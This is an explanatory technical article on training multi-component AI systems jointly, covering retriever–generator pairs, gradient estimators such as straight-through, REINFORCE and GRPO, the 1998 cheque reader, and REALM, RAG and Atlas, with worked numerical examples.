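# Joint training of multi-component AI systems by gradients and reinforcement learning

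## Separate and joint training of AI components

Many AI systems consist of several learned parts. A search assistant may use one model to find documents and another to write an answer from them. A self-driving car may have one part that detects other road users, one that predicts where they will go and one that plans a path. Developers can train each part on its own task and then connect the parts, or they can train several parts together to improve the performance of the whole system. This choice affects accuracy, cost, and whether developers can tell what each part does, test it alone, or replace it without disturbing the rest.

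The simplest case is a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia. If a user asks which river flows through Vienna, a *retriever* searches the collection and picks a handful of documents. A *generator*, nowadays a large language model, reads the question and those documents and writes "the Danube". This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write it as two functions in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*. In slightly simpler notation, the retriever z = R(x) turns the question x into retrieved text z, and the generator y = G(x, z) turns the question and the text into the answer y.

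### Components, interfaces and interface meaning

A *component* is a separately identifiable learned part of a system, with its own inputs, its own outputs and usually its own weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Components can also share weights. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a single language model rewrites the question, selects among the retrieved documents and writes the answer, with a different prompt for each job. These are three components because each has distinct inputs and outputs. Several components that together perform one task form a *composite system*.

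The *interface* is whatever one component passes to another. In the question-answering system it is a list of documents. In other systems it may be a sentence, a list of objects with their positions, or a vector of numbers that people cannot interpret directly.

*Interface meaning* is what the passed content is supposed to mean, stated so that someone can check it without running the rest of the system. For the retriever, the statement might be "these documents are relevant to the question", which a person can check from the question and documents alone. If people have already marked the relevant documents for a set of test questions, the check can be scored with a metric such as Recall@5, the fraction of relevant documents that appear in the retriever's top five results.

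Developers often train retrievers on human judgements of relevance, but Chen and colleagues point out that highly relevant documents do not always lead to accurate answers. A document can be relevant to the question without being useful to a particular generator, and nobody can check its usefulness without that generator. Much of the disagreement about joint training stems from this difference, since a shared score for the final answer rewards usefulness to the generator.

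A component's name also doesn't determine what its outputs mean. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of MuZero's three networks maps a state and an action to a future state, as a model of the game would. But DeepMind trained the three networks together to maximise reward and to agree with one another, so the "states" need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

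### Loss, gradient and outcome reward

Training usually starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how far the system's output is from the desired one. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the standard method. The training program computes how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The list of these sensitivities is the *gradient*. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w, where E is the loss and ε sets the step size, and repeats this over many examples.

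*Backpropagation* computes the gradient by working from the output back towards the input. For a system with two components the chain rule of calculus gives:

- generator weights: ∂E/∂w_G = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂w_G
- retriever weights: ∂E/∂w_R = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w_R

The second line is the basis of joint training by gradients. An error in the answer passes back through the generator, across the interface z, and into the retriever. The arithmetic is the same whether the two parts are layers of one network or components built by different teams. But it requires each part's output to change smoothly with its weights and inputs, at least almost everywhere. A list of five documents changes abruptly instead. A slight change in the retriever's weights usually leaves the list the same, until one document suddenly replaces another.

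Reinforcement learning can avoid this obstacle. An *agent* acts in an *environment*, choosing its actions by a rule called a *policy*, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). During training, the agent tries out choices, and those whose results score better become more probable, so no derivative of the score is needed. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, not the steps that led to it.

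Chen and colleagues apply an outcome reward to a longer version of the question-answering system. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, the retriever fetches documents for each, a selector keeps the useful ones and the generator answers. The rewriter, selector and generator receive the same score, the F1 of the final answer. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the system wrote). If the reference answer is "Danube" and the system writes "Danube river", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so each of the three components receives an F1 of 2/3. The retriever is a *frozen component*, one whose weights stay fixed during training, because the team found it hard to treat as an agent.

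Small penalties supplement the shared score. The rewriter loses 0.5 for producing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeating a document or breaking the required format, and the generator loses 0.5 for an overlong answer. No reward term measures whether the sub-questions are sensible or the selected documents relevant. The components are still somewhat constrained, because each first goes through supervised training on its own task and the reward also penalizes drifting away from that starting point.

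### Three training regimes

Developers can train the components of such systems in three ways, which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls independent, sequential and joint. In *separate* (or independent) training, each component has its own objective and receives no signal from the system's final result. In *sequential* training, as *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) describes it, developers prepare either component first, freeze it, and then train the other with the frozen one in place. In *joint* training, two or more components are updated to improve the same measure of the whole system's result.

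| Regime | What the retriever learns from | What the generator learns from | What people can check on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Questions paired with relevant documents | Questions, documents and correct answers | The retriever, by Recall@5; the generator, by its answers to a fixed set of documents |
| Sequential, retriever first | Questions paired with relevant documents; then frozen | Correct answers, given the frozen retriever's documents | The retriever, as above; the generator too, though it has adapted to one retriever |
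| Joint | How far its documents improve the generator's answer | Correct answers, given documents from a retriever that is itself changing | The final answer; the retriever only where relevance labels exist, and training did not aim at them |

The case for joint training is that separately trained components may fit together badly. Asai and colleagues note that irrelevant text easily distracts language models whose training included no retrieval. The benefit of joint training can be small, however. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained four retriever–generator pairs in several ways on two sets of questions, HotPotQA and PopQA. On HotPotQA, the untrained systems gave exactly the reference answer 10.3% of the time. Separate training raised this to 29.3%, and two joint methods reached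 29.1% and 29.5%. On PopQA, the figures were 12.6% untrained, 40.6% with separate training, and 41.4% and 41.6% with joint training. Joint training took longer on HotPotQA, about 49 hours against 27, but it did not need anyone to label the relevant documents.

In the same experiment, the jointly trained retrievers, which learned only from answer quality, had higher Recall@5 than those trained on relevance labels. They scored about 24% against 21.4% on HotPotQA, and about 33% against 30.8% on PopQA. Here, at least, training for the final answer also made the retriever better at finding relevant documents. Lawton and colleagues caution that larger training batches might have helped the label-trained retrievers. They also made only one pass through the data, which leaves little time for components to drift from their intended roles.

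The generator also benefited from a better retriever without being retrained. In the separate regime, it had been trained on documents from an untuned retriever. When the team substituted the tuned retriever, exact matches on PopQA rose from 32.1% to 40.6%.

The boundaries between regimes are less clear in practice than in the table. Lawton and colleagues also tried a two-phase scheme that trains the generator while the retriever is frozen, then trains the retriever while the generator is frozen. The phases are sequential, but both use the likelihood of the correct answer as their objective, as in joint training. For questions about what the interface between the components means, this shared training signal is more informative than the order of training.

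### What "end-to-end" describes

*End-to-end training* is joint training in which the signal from the final output reaches every component. The term describes how developers trained a system, not how many components it has. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) uses the term for training all components at once, without needing labels for the intermediate steps. In its system, a retriever still passes a list of passages to a generator.

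Much of the confusion about the term "end-to-end" comes from research on driving, where it long meant the opposite of "modular". *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) contrasts a pipeline of many modules with an approach that treats the entire pipeline as one learning task. Its definition requires only that a neural network make the main driving decisions, and explicitly sets no condition on the number of training stages. Under that usage, a network trained in several stages could count as end-to-end, while calling a jointly trained chain of modules end-to-end might seem contradictory.

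The meaning of "end-to-end" has since shifted. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term overloaded. In its narrowest sense it refers to a network that maps camera images directly to steering commands, but many influential systems now keep maps, object representations and predictions of movement as intermediate steps. UniAD, for example, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. Guan and colleagues count such systems as end-to-end because training couples their parts to the final driving behaviour. Waymo also trains the separate components of its driving system jointly.

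The label "end-to-end" therefore does not indicate whether a system has readable interfaces. Joint training also does not always update every component. Chen and colleagues describe their method as end-to-end optimisation, yet their retriever stays frozen, so the system is jointly trained but not end-to-end in the stricter sense.

### The cheque reader of 1998

Joint training of a composite system predates today's language models by decades. At AT&T's research laboratories, LeCun and colleagues built a machine that reads the amount on a bank cheque. Bottou (1997), in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks*, had already presented the approach at a conference. The reader works in five stages:

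1. A field locator finds regions of the cheque that may contain the amount.
2. A segmenter cuts each region into pieces of ink that may be characters.
3. A neural network, LeNet-5, scores each candidate against 95 printable characters and a class for rubbish.
4. A grammar stage discards strings that could not be an amount.
5. A final stage picks the best remaining reading.

The stages pass graphs to one another, which is why the team called the design a *graph transformer network*. Each path through a graph is one possible reading, and each link on the path carries a numerical penalty that is low when that step is plausible. The loss compares the combined penalty of the correct readings with that of all readings. Although the graph is discrete, the penalties vary smoothly with the weights, so the gradient of the loss can run back through them from stage to stage.

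Training on whole cheques also removed a labelling problem. To train the character recogniser alone, someone would have to label badly cut pieces of ink consistently, which is hard. The right half of a severed 4, for example, could be labelled as a 1 or as no character at all. Joint training needs only the correct amount for each cheque. The team first set the field locator and segmenter by hand and trained the recogniser on labelled characters, then trained on the final result. In practice, they could carry the gradient back only as far as the segmenter.

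On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17% for a human to handle. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made tuning easy. They call the importance of global (joint) training "only minor" in this task because it adjusted only a small subset of the parameters.

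Their experiments on handwritten words give better evidence. They tested the system on 881 lower-case words before and after training the recogniser and the later stages together at the word level. With a dictionary of 25,461 words to constrain the reading, word errors fell from 4.6% to 3.2%. Without a dictionary, they fell from 22.5% to 17%, and from 38% to 26% in a second design that swept the recogniser across the word instead of cutting the word into pieces. The joint phase also used a database of 3,500 words, so some of the gain may come from the data rather than the shared objective.

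### Bounded services and known tasks

Drexler's influential *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) models advanced AI as an expanding collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. General capability comes from combining these services, including the service of developing new ones. Much of the model's appeal for safety is that people would know what each service is for and could train and test it for that purpose. Drexler grants that end-to-end training could leave component functions that no one can identify, separate or test, but expects broad systems to keep differentiated parts. Critics of end-to-end training are less confident. Ought compares a question-answering system whose search, extraction and summarising steps each learn from human demonstrations or feedback with one that learns only to map questions to answers. Ought argues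 that developers who start with the first kind can almost always improve a chosen overall score by training through the whole system, but that doing so "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them in isolation. The question is whether, and under what conditions, joint training removes the known, checkable task on which Drexler's model relies.

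## How a training signal crosses an interface that has no gradient

Backpropagation cannot pass through an interface that changes abruptly, such as a list of chosen documents, a sentence, or a call to a search engine. Developers routinely use several other methods to carry a training signal across these discrete interfaces. They can therefore train the components jointly, and a discrete interface is not enough to keep each component to its own task. The methods differ in how accurate the signal is and how much computation it takes to obtain.

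### Where the chain rule stops

A continuous interface poses no difficulty. Suppose an upstream component multiplies its input x by a weight w and passes on the number z = wx. A downstream component multiplies z by its own weight v to produce y = vz. If x = 1, w = 2 and v = 3, then z = 2 and y = 6. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is E = ½(y − 5)², the chain rule gives

∂E/∂w = (y − 5) · v · x = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

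The positive sign means a smaller w would lower the loss. The upstream component can therefore improve without a target value for z. The same calculation works when z is a vector of thousands of numbers.

Now suppose the upstream component rounds z to the nearest whole number before passing it on. Weights of 2 and 2.1 both give z = 2. Because z changes only in jumps, ∂z/∂w is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The chain rule multiplies by ∂z/∂w, so the gradient for w is also zero and w gets no training signal.

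Choosing documents has the same effect. Typically a component gives each of m candidates a score s_i, turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and passes on the k candidates with the highest scores. Some systems also weight the chosen documents by these probabilities, which lets a little gradient through. But Gong, Sun and Li (2026) point out in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* that this gradient only teaches the component how to weight the documents it has already chosen. The gradient carries no direct information about which other documents the component should have chosen, and there are 201,376 ways to choose five documents from just 32 candidates.

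When one language model passes text to another, the chain of derivatives between them breaks at every *token* (a word or piece of a word). The first model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then draws one, and the next model receives only that token. If a small change in the first model's weights moves a token's probability from 0.31 to 0.32, the next model will usually receive exactly the same text as before.

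The way round is to work with the probabilities. A choice jumps from one option to another, but the probability of each option changes smoothly with the weights, and so does the *expected* result. Suppose a retriever picks document A with probability 0.6 and document B with probability 0.4. The generator then answers correctly 20% of the time with A and 90% of the time with B. Expected success is J = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. For softmax probabilities, the gradient of J on the score of document i is p_i × (r_i − J), where r_i is the success rate with that document:

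- B's score: 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.48) = 0.168
- A's score: 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.48) = −0.168

Changing the two scores by these amounts raises B's probability from 0.40 to 0.48 and expected success from 0.48 to 0.54. The calculation does not include whether a human would judge B relevant. B gains probability because this generator succeeds more often with it, which may be because B states the answer or because B's wording steers this generator towards the answer.

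### Summing over a few candidates

With two documents, the training program can simply try both. The general formula, which *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* takes as its starting point, is

p(y|x) = Σ_h p(h|x) · p(y|x, h),

where h runs over every passage in the collection. The right-hand side is smooth in the weights of both components, so ordinary backpropagation works. But a Wikipedia collection may hold 24 million passages, and nobody can run a generator 24 million times per question. The usual shortcut is to sum over only the top few passages, often ten.

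For a given list, this method has no sampling noise and requires one generator run per listed passage. However, it is biased because the sum assigns probability zero to every passage outside the list. If document B were ranked eleventh, its gradient would be zero instead of 0.168, however useful it was. The method is also impractical when the interface is free text, because a handful of candidate sentences covers a tiny fraction of what the upstream model might write.

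*Joint Stochastic Approximation* reduces this bias by adding a second retriever during training, which reads both the question and the correct answer and proposes passages. The program accepts or rejects each passage based on the probability the components assign it, then treats accepted passages as if a person had labelled them correct. Training takes somewhat longer, at 29 to 30 seconds for ten iterations compared with 23 for the simple top-ten sum.

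### Relaxations and the straight-through estimator

Another approach is to replace the discrete choice with a smooth one. The retriever could pass on a blend, such as 60% of A's vector and 40% of B's, instead of choosing A or B. Such *relaxations* let the gradient through, but they typically require the system to process every candidate. They also train the downstream component on blends that it will never receive in use.

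The *straight-through estimator*, which dates from 2013, avoids this by treating the two directions of computation differently. Going forward, the system makes a real choice. Going backward, the training program pretends that the system had passed on the smooth probabilities. The formula is

z = z_hard + z_soft − sg(z_soft),

where z_hard is the actual choice, z_soft is the smooth version, and sg ("stop-gradient") tells the program to treat its contents as a constant. In the forward direction the two soft terms cancel and leave the real choice. In the backward direction only the middle term has a derivative.

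A widely used variant, *Gumbel-softmax*, makes the choice random. The program adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the option with the highest total. This selects each option with exactly its softmax probability. The gradient flows through softmax((s + noise)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how closely the smooth version resembles a hard choice. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a small τ gives low bias but high variance. *Differentiable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Predicting Cellular Responses to Gene Perturbation* (2026) applies the technique to each retrieved item separately, so the system can learn to include several items or none.

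The two-document example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the system picks A. The basic straight-through estimator measures how fast success would change if A's vector moved slightly towards B's, and multiplies this slope by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If success rose in a straight line from 0.2 at A to 0.9 at B, the slope would be 0.7 and the estimate would be 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.168, which is correct. But real generators do not respond linearly. If the slope near A were only 0.1, the estimate would be 0.024, and if a slight blend of the two vectors lowered success, the estimate could have the wrong sign. Taking more samples would not remove this error.

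In return, the estimator is fairly steady and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the downstream component. It produces a separate signal for every token that crosses the interface. However, the backward pass requires access to the downstream component's weights.

### The policy gradient

The policy gradient is a form of reinforcement learning, so it needs only a score for the result. It rests on the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, which turns the gradient of an expected reward into an average that the program can estimate by sampling:

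∇J = E[(r − b) · ∇log p(choice)].

Here r is the reward and b is a *baseline*, a typical reward to compare it with. The program samples a choice, runs the rest of the system, and makes the choice more probable if the reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Ronald Williams called the basic version REINFORCE in a 1992 paper.

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled choice leaves the estimate unbiased. Without a baseline, a run that picks B and succeeds gives an estimate of 0.6 for the gradient on B's score, a run that picks A and succeeds gives −0.4, and any failure gives 0. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to 0.168, but their standard deviation is 0.35, about twice the quantity being estimated. Setting the baseline at 0.48 keeps this average and cuts the standard deviation to 0.18. For this single choice between two documents, bringing the typical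 error down to a tenth of the true value would take roughly 430 runs without the baseline and 120 with it.

The same formula can train several components at once. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system in which a language model decides whether to search, writes a query, reads what a retriever returns and then translates. During training, the retriever samples documents with probabilities set by its scores. The log-probability of a whole run is then the sum of the model's log-probabilities for its tokens and the retriever's for its documents. A single score for the final translation multiplies both parts of the sum, so it trains both components even though they are connected only by text.

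#### GRPO

Most recent work on language models uses a form of the policy gradient called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), introduced in 2024. For each input, the program samples a group of G complete outputs, scores them, and computes an *advantage* for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The group mean serves as the baseline, so the program does not need to train a separate model to predict rewards. If one of four runs succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful run gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, so raising one output's advantage necessarily lowers the advantage of others.

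The update also has two safeguards. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the program sampled it. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i),

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The clipping removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability by more than a fraction ε of its earlier value, often 20%, in one update.

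*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximizes. GRPO maximizes a transformed version of the average success rate, rather than the average itself, which gives extra weight to inputs on which the system nearly always or nearly never succeeds. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and maximizes the plain average.

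GRPO works even when the next component has no learned weights. In *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries, using the quality of the resulting ranking as the reward. For some training inputs, the search system was BM25, a fixed formula that scores documents by matching words. BM25 did not change, so this was not joint training, but the final ranking still provided a training signal for the model that wrote the query. *It Takes Two to Match* (2026) trains both sides of such an interface. One language model writes keywords for queries, another writes keywords for items, and an index matches the two sets. The models are trained alternately, with the other side's index held fixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the GRPO formula to tool calls. Forming groups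 is harder when several language models act in turn, because their inputs differ from run to run.

### Imitating the downstream component's preferences

Developers can also turn the problem into ordinary supervised learning. The program tries each candidate document with the generator, records how well the generator does, and trains the retriever to give higher scores to the documents that helped. One general form sets a target probability for each document,

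q_i = exp(u_i/β) / Σ_j exp(u_j/β),

where u_i measures the generator's performance with document i and β controls how strongly the target favours the best one. Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards q. REPLUG, a 2024 method that Gong and colleagues use for comparison, works in this way, using how well a language model predicts the correct text after reading each document.

With success rates of 0.2 and 0.9 and β = 0.5, the target for B is 0.80, so B's probability rises from 0.4 towards 0.80. The exact gradient also raises it, but a retriever that maximised expected success would end up choosing B every time. A smaller β brings the two objectives closer. This method has much less noise than the policy gradient because it compares documents directly while everything else stays fixed. It needs at least one generator run per candidate, and a candidate that the program never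 tries gets no credit.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with the policy gradient on the same retriever. In their version, they trained the translator and froze it, then tried candidate documents one at a time and trained the retriever to prefer whichever gave the best translation. They tested both methods on translations that require background knowledge, using a penalty score called MQM, on which zero means no errors. From English to Chinese, the untuned retriever scored −4.58, the policy gradient −4.41 and imitation −4.27. From English to German, the figures were −5.98, −5.89 and −5.54. They attribute the difference to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out how much each component contributed to a shared result. A single reward covers many word choices but only a few document choices, so little of the signal concerns the retriever. On idioms, where the untuned retriever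 already found useful entries about 95% of the time, neither method made much difference.

### One generator trained both ways

*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) directly compares straight-through training with reinforcement learning. Its system, Re³Rank, orders up to 50 retrieved documents by relevance. A generator reads the question and the documents and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A second model, the scorer, reads the same material followed by the reasoning. The system ranks the documents by how much attention two selected parts of the scorer give each one while processing the reasoning. The interface between the two models is therefore text, though no person needs to read it.

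In the main experiments, the straight-through estimator carried the ranking loss from the scorer back into the generator, and one backward pass updated both. The table shows results for the version with 4 billion parameters per model, averaged over nine test sets. Recall@3 is the same measure as Recall@5, but for the top three places. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten, giving more credit for relevant documents placed higher.

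| Training | Recall@3 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer only | 76.35 | 81.83 |
| Scorer, then generator by GRPO | 76.31 | 81.77 |
| Scorer, then generator by PPO | 76.38 | 81.90 |
| Both together, straight-through | 76.70 | 82.23 |

PPO is an older policy-gradient method that trains a separate model to predict rewards. Neither form of reinforcement learning made a noticeable difference. Joint training raised Recall@3 by 0.35 points and NDCG@10 by 0.40, small gains compared with the 4.62 points that training the scorer at all added to Recall@3.

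The team could see part of the problem before reinforcement learning began. The reward was the NDCG@10 that the frozen scorer produced from each piece of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained generator already averaged 0.920, and 73% of groups of eight samples received identical rewards. GRPO learns nothing from such a group because every advantage is zero. The team therefore kept only the 6,633 harder questions, on which 18% of groups were tied. Even so, the average reward stayed around 0.60 through 200 updates. The generator's outputs drifted steadily away from those of the original model but became no more useful to the scorer.

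Yan and colleagues offer several explanations. The scorer had learned from the original generator's reasoning, so it could reward more of that style but could not make use of new ones. Its mistakes also limited the rewards, so even the best of eight samples averaged only 0.684 on the harder questions. And reasoning that happened to help on one question did not reveal a way of writing that would help on others. They think the straight-through method did better because both models could adapt to each other.

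The straight-through run updated both models, while the reinforcement learning runs updated only the generator and kept the scorer frozen, so some of the difference may come from updating the models together rather than from the choice of estimator. Straight-through training of the generator alone, with an untrained scorer, raised Recall@3 by 1.52 points, so the generator can improve with a frozen scorer. But the untrained scorer also left more room for improvement. A cleaner test would keep training the scorer during reinforcement learning.

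The straight-through gradient was approximate. Yan and colleagues show that it estimates the effect of replacing one token at a time, is accurate only for tokens with similar vectors, and does not compare complete alternative passages. But it gave the generator a usable signal for every token, whereas reinforcement learning gave it one number for the whole passage.

### Barriers that remain

Many of the strongest models are available only as a service, so outside developers cannot change their weights or run a backward pass through them. This rules out the straight-through estimator, but not methods that need only a score. Li and colleagues trained a small open model to decide when to search and what to search for, using the quality of translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reward. On knowledge-heavy texts, the penalty score for Claude's translations improved from −1.85 to −1.62 in Chinese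 and from −1.25 to −1.04 in German. On idioms, it barely changed. Only the small model could adapt, so this is closer to sequential than to joint training.

Noise is a more general obstacle, and it sometimes makes a biased method the better choice. Gong and colleagues combine a low-variance gradient, which trains a system to weight the items it has chosen, with a policy gradient, which trains it to choose them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the policy gradient, and only λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate. They tested this on mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few sub-networks to process each token. With 3 of 128 sub-networks chosen, an intermediate λ beat λ = 0 by 2.0 points of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It beat λ = 1 by 7.0 points, so the unbiased estimate did worse than using no policy gradient. In their experiments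 on choosing documents for a frozen language model, combining the two gradients also beat the top-k sum, REPLUG-style imitation and a pure policy gradient.

Reinforcement learning also needs rewards that vary. If a system succeeds on an input with probability p, a group of G independent samples is all successes or all failures with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this is below 1% when p = 0.48 but 66% when p = 0.95. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a standard run on mathematics problems with groups of eight and found no variation in reward at 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found no variation in 85% of groups at the worst point of training. A method called DAPO excludes such groups from the update but does not create a signal from them.

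A discrete interface can also cause tied rewards. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to rewrite documents so that a search system ranks them better, but many rewrites get the same reward because they don't change the ranking.

Rewards can also vary and still mislead early in training. At first, Li and colleagues' model wrote poor search queries and often got the format wrong, so translating without a search scored better and the system learned almost never to search. To prevent this, the team first trained it on successful examples of searching, then applied a temporary penalty so that it would not search every time. The model then searched for 31% of Chinese idioms and 77% of English ones, and translated better than versions that never or always searched.

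Finally, every estimate requires running some or all of the system. To train a component that selects documents, *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) samples eight sets of documents for each question and runs the generator ten times on each set, a total of 80 runs per question. Li and colleagues report that training their translation model took between 47 and 382 GPU hours, depending on the dataset. If training also changes the retriever's document encoder, the stored index of documents goes out of date, and rebuilding it takes additional computation that grows with the size of the collection.

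## Retriever and generator trained together

The retriever in a question-answering system usually contains two neural networks, called encoders. One turns the question into a vector, and the other turns each document into a vector of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors is the document's score. A document's vector does not depend on the question, so developers compute the vectors for the whole collection in advance and store them in an *index*. A search program can then find the highest-scoring documents quickly, even among millions.

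### One joint update

Suppose the training question is "Which river flows through Vienna?" and the correct answer is "Danube". One update goes as follows:

1. The question encoder turns the question x into a vector.
2. The search program finds the documents whose stored vectors have the highest dot products with it. Suppose it returns three.
3. A softmax turns the three scores into retrieval probabilities p(z|x), say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
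4. The generator reads the question with each document in turn and computes the probability of the correct answer, p(y|x, z), say 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05.
5. The program combines these into the *marginal likelihood*, p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z) = 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.30. The loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20.
6. Backpropagation carries the loss back to both components and updates their weights.

The retriever's gradient is the same as in the earlier example with documents A and B, except that taking the logarithm divides it by p(y|x). Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, show that the gradient of log p(y|x) on the score of document z is

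r(z) = [p(y|x, z) / p(y|x) − 1] · p(z|x).

This gives −0.33, +0.50 and −0.17 for the three documents. A document's score rises only if the document makes the correct answer more probable than the listed documents do on average.

The generator learns from all three documents, weighting each by its share of the credit, p(z|x) · p(y|x, z) / p(y|x). The shares are 0.17, 0.80 and 0.03, so most of the generator's update comes from the second document. Subtracting the retrieval probabilities from these shares gives r(z) again (0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for the second document), so each update pulls the retriever's probabilities towards the credit shares.

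This feedback can fail at the start of training. If the retriever begins with poor vectors, it returns documents that have little to do with the question, and the generator learns to ignore them. The probability of the answer is then the same for every document, so r(z) is always zero and the retriever cannot improve. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

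### The stale index

Training can change the retriever's scores through either encoder, by moving the question's vector towards the second document's vector or the second document's vector towards the question's. Any update to the document encoder makes the index *stale*, because the encoder would now give every document in the collection a different vector, but the index still holds the old ones.

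Guu and colleagues trained the model in one job while a parallel job re-encoded all 13 million passages with a snapshot of the model's weights, producing a new index about every 500 training steps. Between index updates, the program used the stale vectors only to select documents, then rescored those documents with the current encoder before calculating the gradient.

When the team refreshed the index 30 times less often, exact matches on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. The share of questions with the answer in the top five passages fell from 38.5% to 15.1%. That share was 13.9% before joint training, so the stale index eliminated nearly all of the retriever's improvement.

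Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, estimate the extra computation that refreshing requires, as a fraction of the cost of training with a fixed retriever:

overhead = (N · P_R) / (4 · B · K · P_G · S).

Here N is the number of documents in the index, P_R and P_G are the numbers of parameters in the retriever and generator, B is the batch size, K is the number of documents per question, and S is the number of training steps between refreshes. With 37 million passages, a generator 25 times the size of the retriever, batches of 64, 20 documents per question and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the overhead is about 30%. Refreshing every 500 steps would double the overhead.

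Two other options take less compute. The program can fetch ten times as many documents as it needs from the stale index and rescore them with the current encoder, which adds about 10% to the compute. Or developers can freeze the document encoder and train only the question encoder, which adds no compute because the index never goes out of date.

However, joint training can be much less accurate when the document encoder is frozen. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* tests this on OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with only 68,000 passages, where rebuilding the index takes less than two minutes. The untuned retriever ranked the correct passage first 31.2% of the time. Joint training with the usual sum over the top ten passages raised this to 39.0% with a frozen document encoder, and to 47.8% with a trained one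 and an index rebuilt every 100 steps.

### From REALM to Atlas

REALM, which Google researchers released in February 2020, applied joint training to general text before any question answering. The team blanked out names and dates in sentences from Wikipedia or news articles, and the system retrieved passages to help fill the gaps. This phase updated both encoders and the *reader*, a model that picks the answer out of a passage instead of writing it. The team then adapted the system to questions, updating the question encoder and the reader but freezing the document encoder. On NaturalQuestions, REALM's answers were exact matches for 40.4% of questions, compared with 33.3% for ORQA, a similar system without the joint pre-training.

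To find out which component had improved during joint pre-training, Guu and colleagues reset one or both to their earlier state before training them on question answering. The exact-match score on a development set was 31.3% with both reset, 35.3% with only the retriever reset, 37.4% with only the reader reset, and 38.2% with neither reset. Most of the gain therefore remained when the retriever was paired with a reader that had not been pre-trained with it, although the two still adapted to each other during question-answering training.

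In May 2020, Lewis, Perez and colleagues replaced the reader with a generator in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which gave RAG its name. They trained the question encoder and the generator but kept the document encoder and its index of 21 million passages fixed, because they found that they could get strong results without refreshing the index. One version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single document supports the whole answer. The other, RAG-Token, sums over the retrieved documents separately for each token, so an answer about Hemingway can take one book title from one document and a second from another.

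Lewis and colleagues' retriever had already learned from relevance labels, so their experiment shows what joint training adds. Updating the question encoder, rather than keeping the whole retriever frozen, raised RAG-Sequence's exact matches from 41.2% to 44.0% on NaturalQuestions and from 52.1% to 55.8% on TriviaQA. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.5%, but the word-matching formula BM25 did better, at 75.1%. The researchers suggest that word matching suits claims about named people and places.

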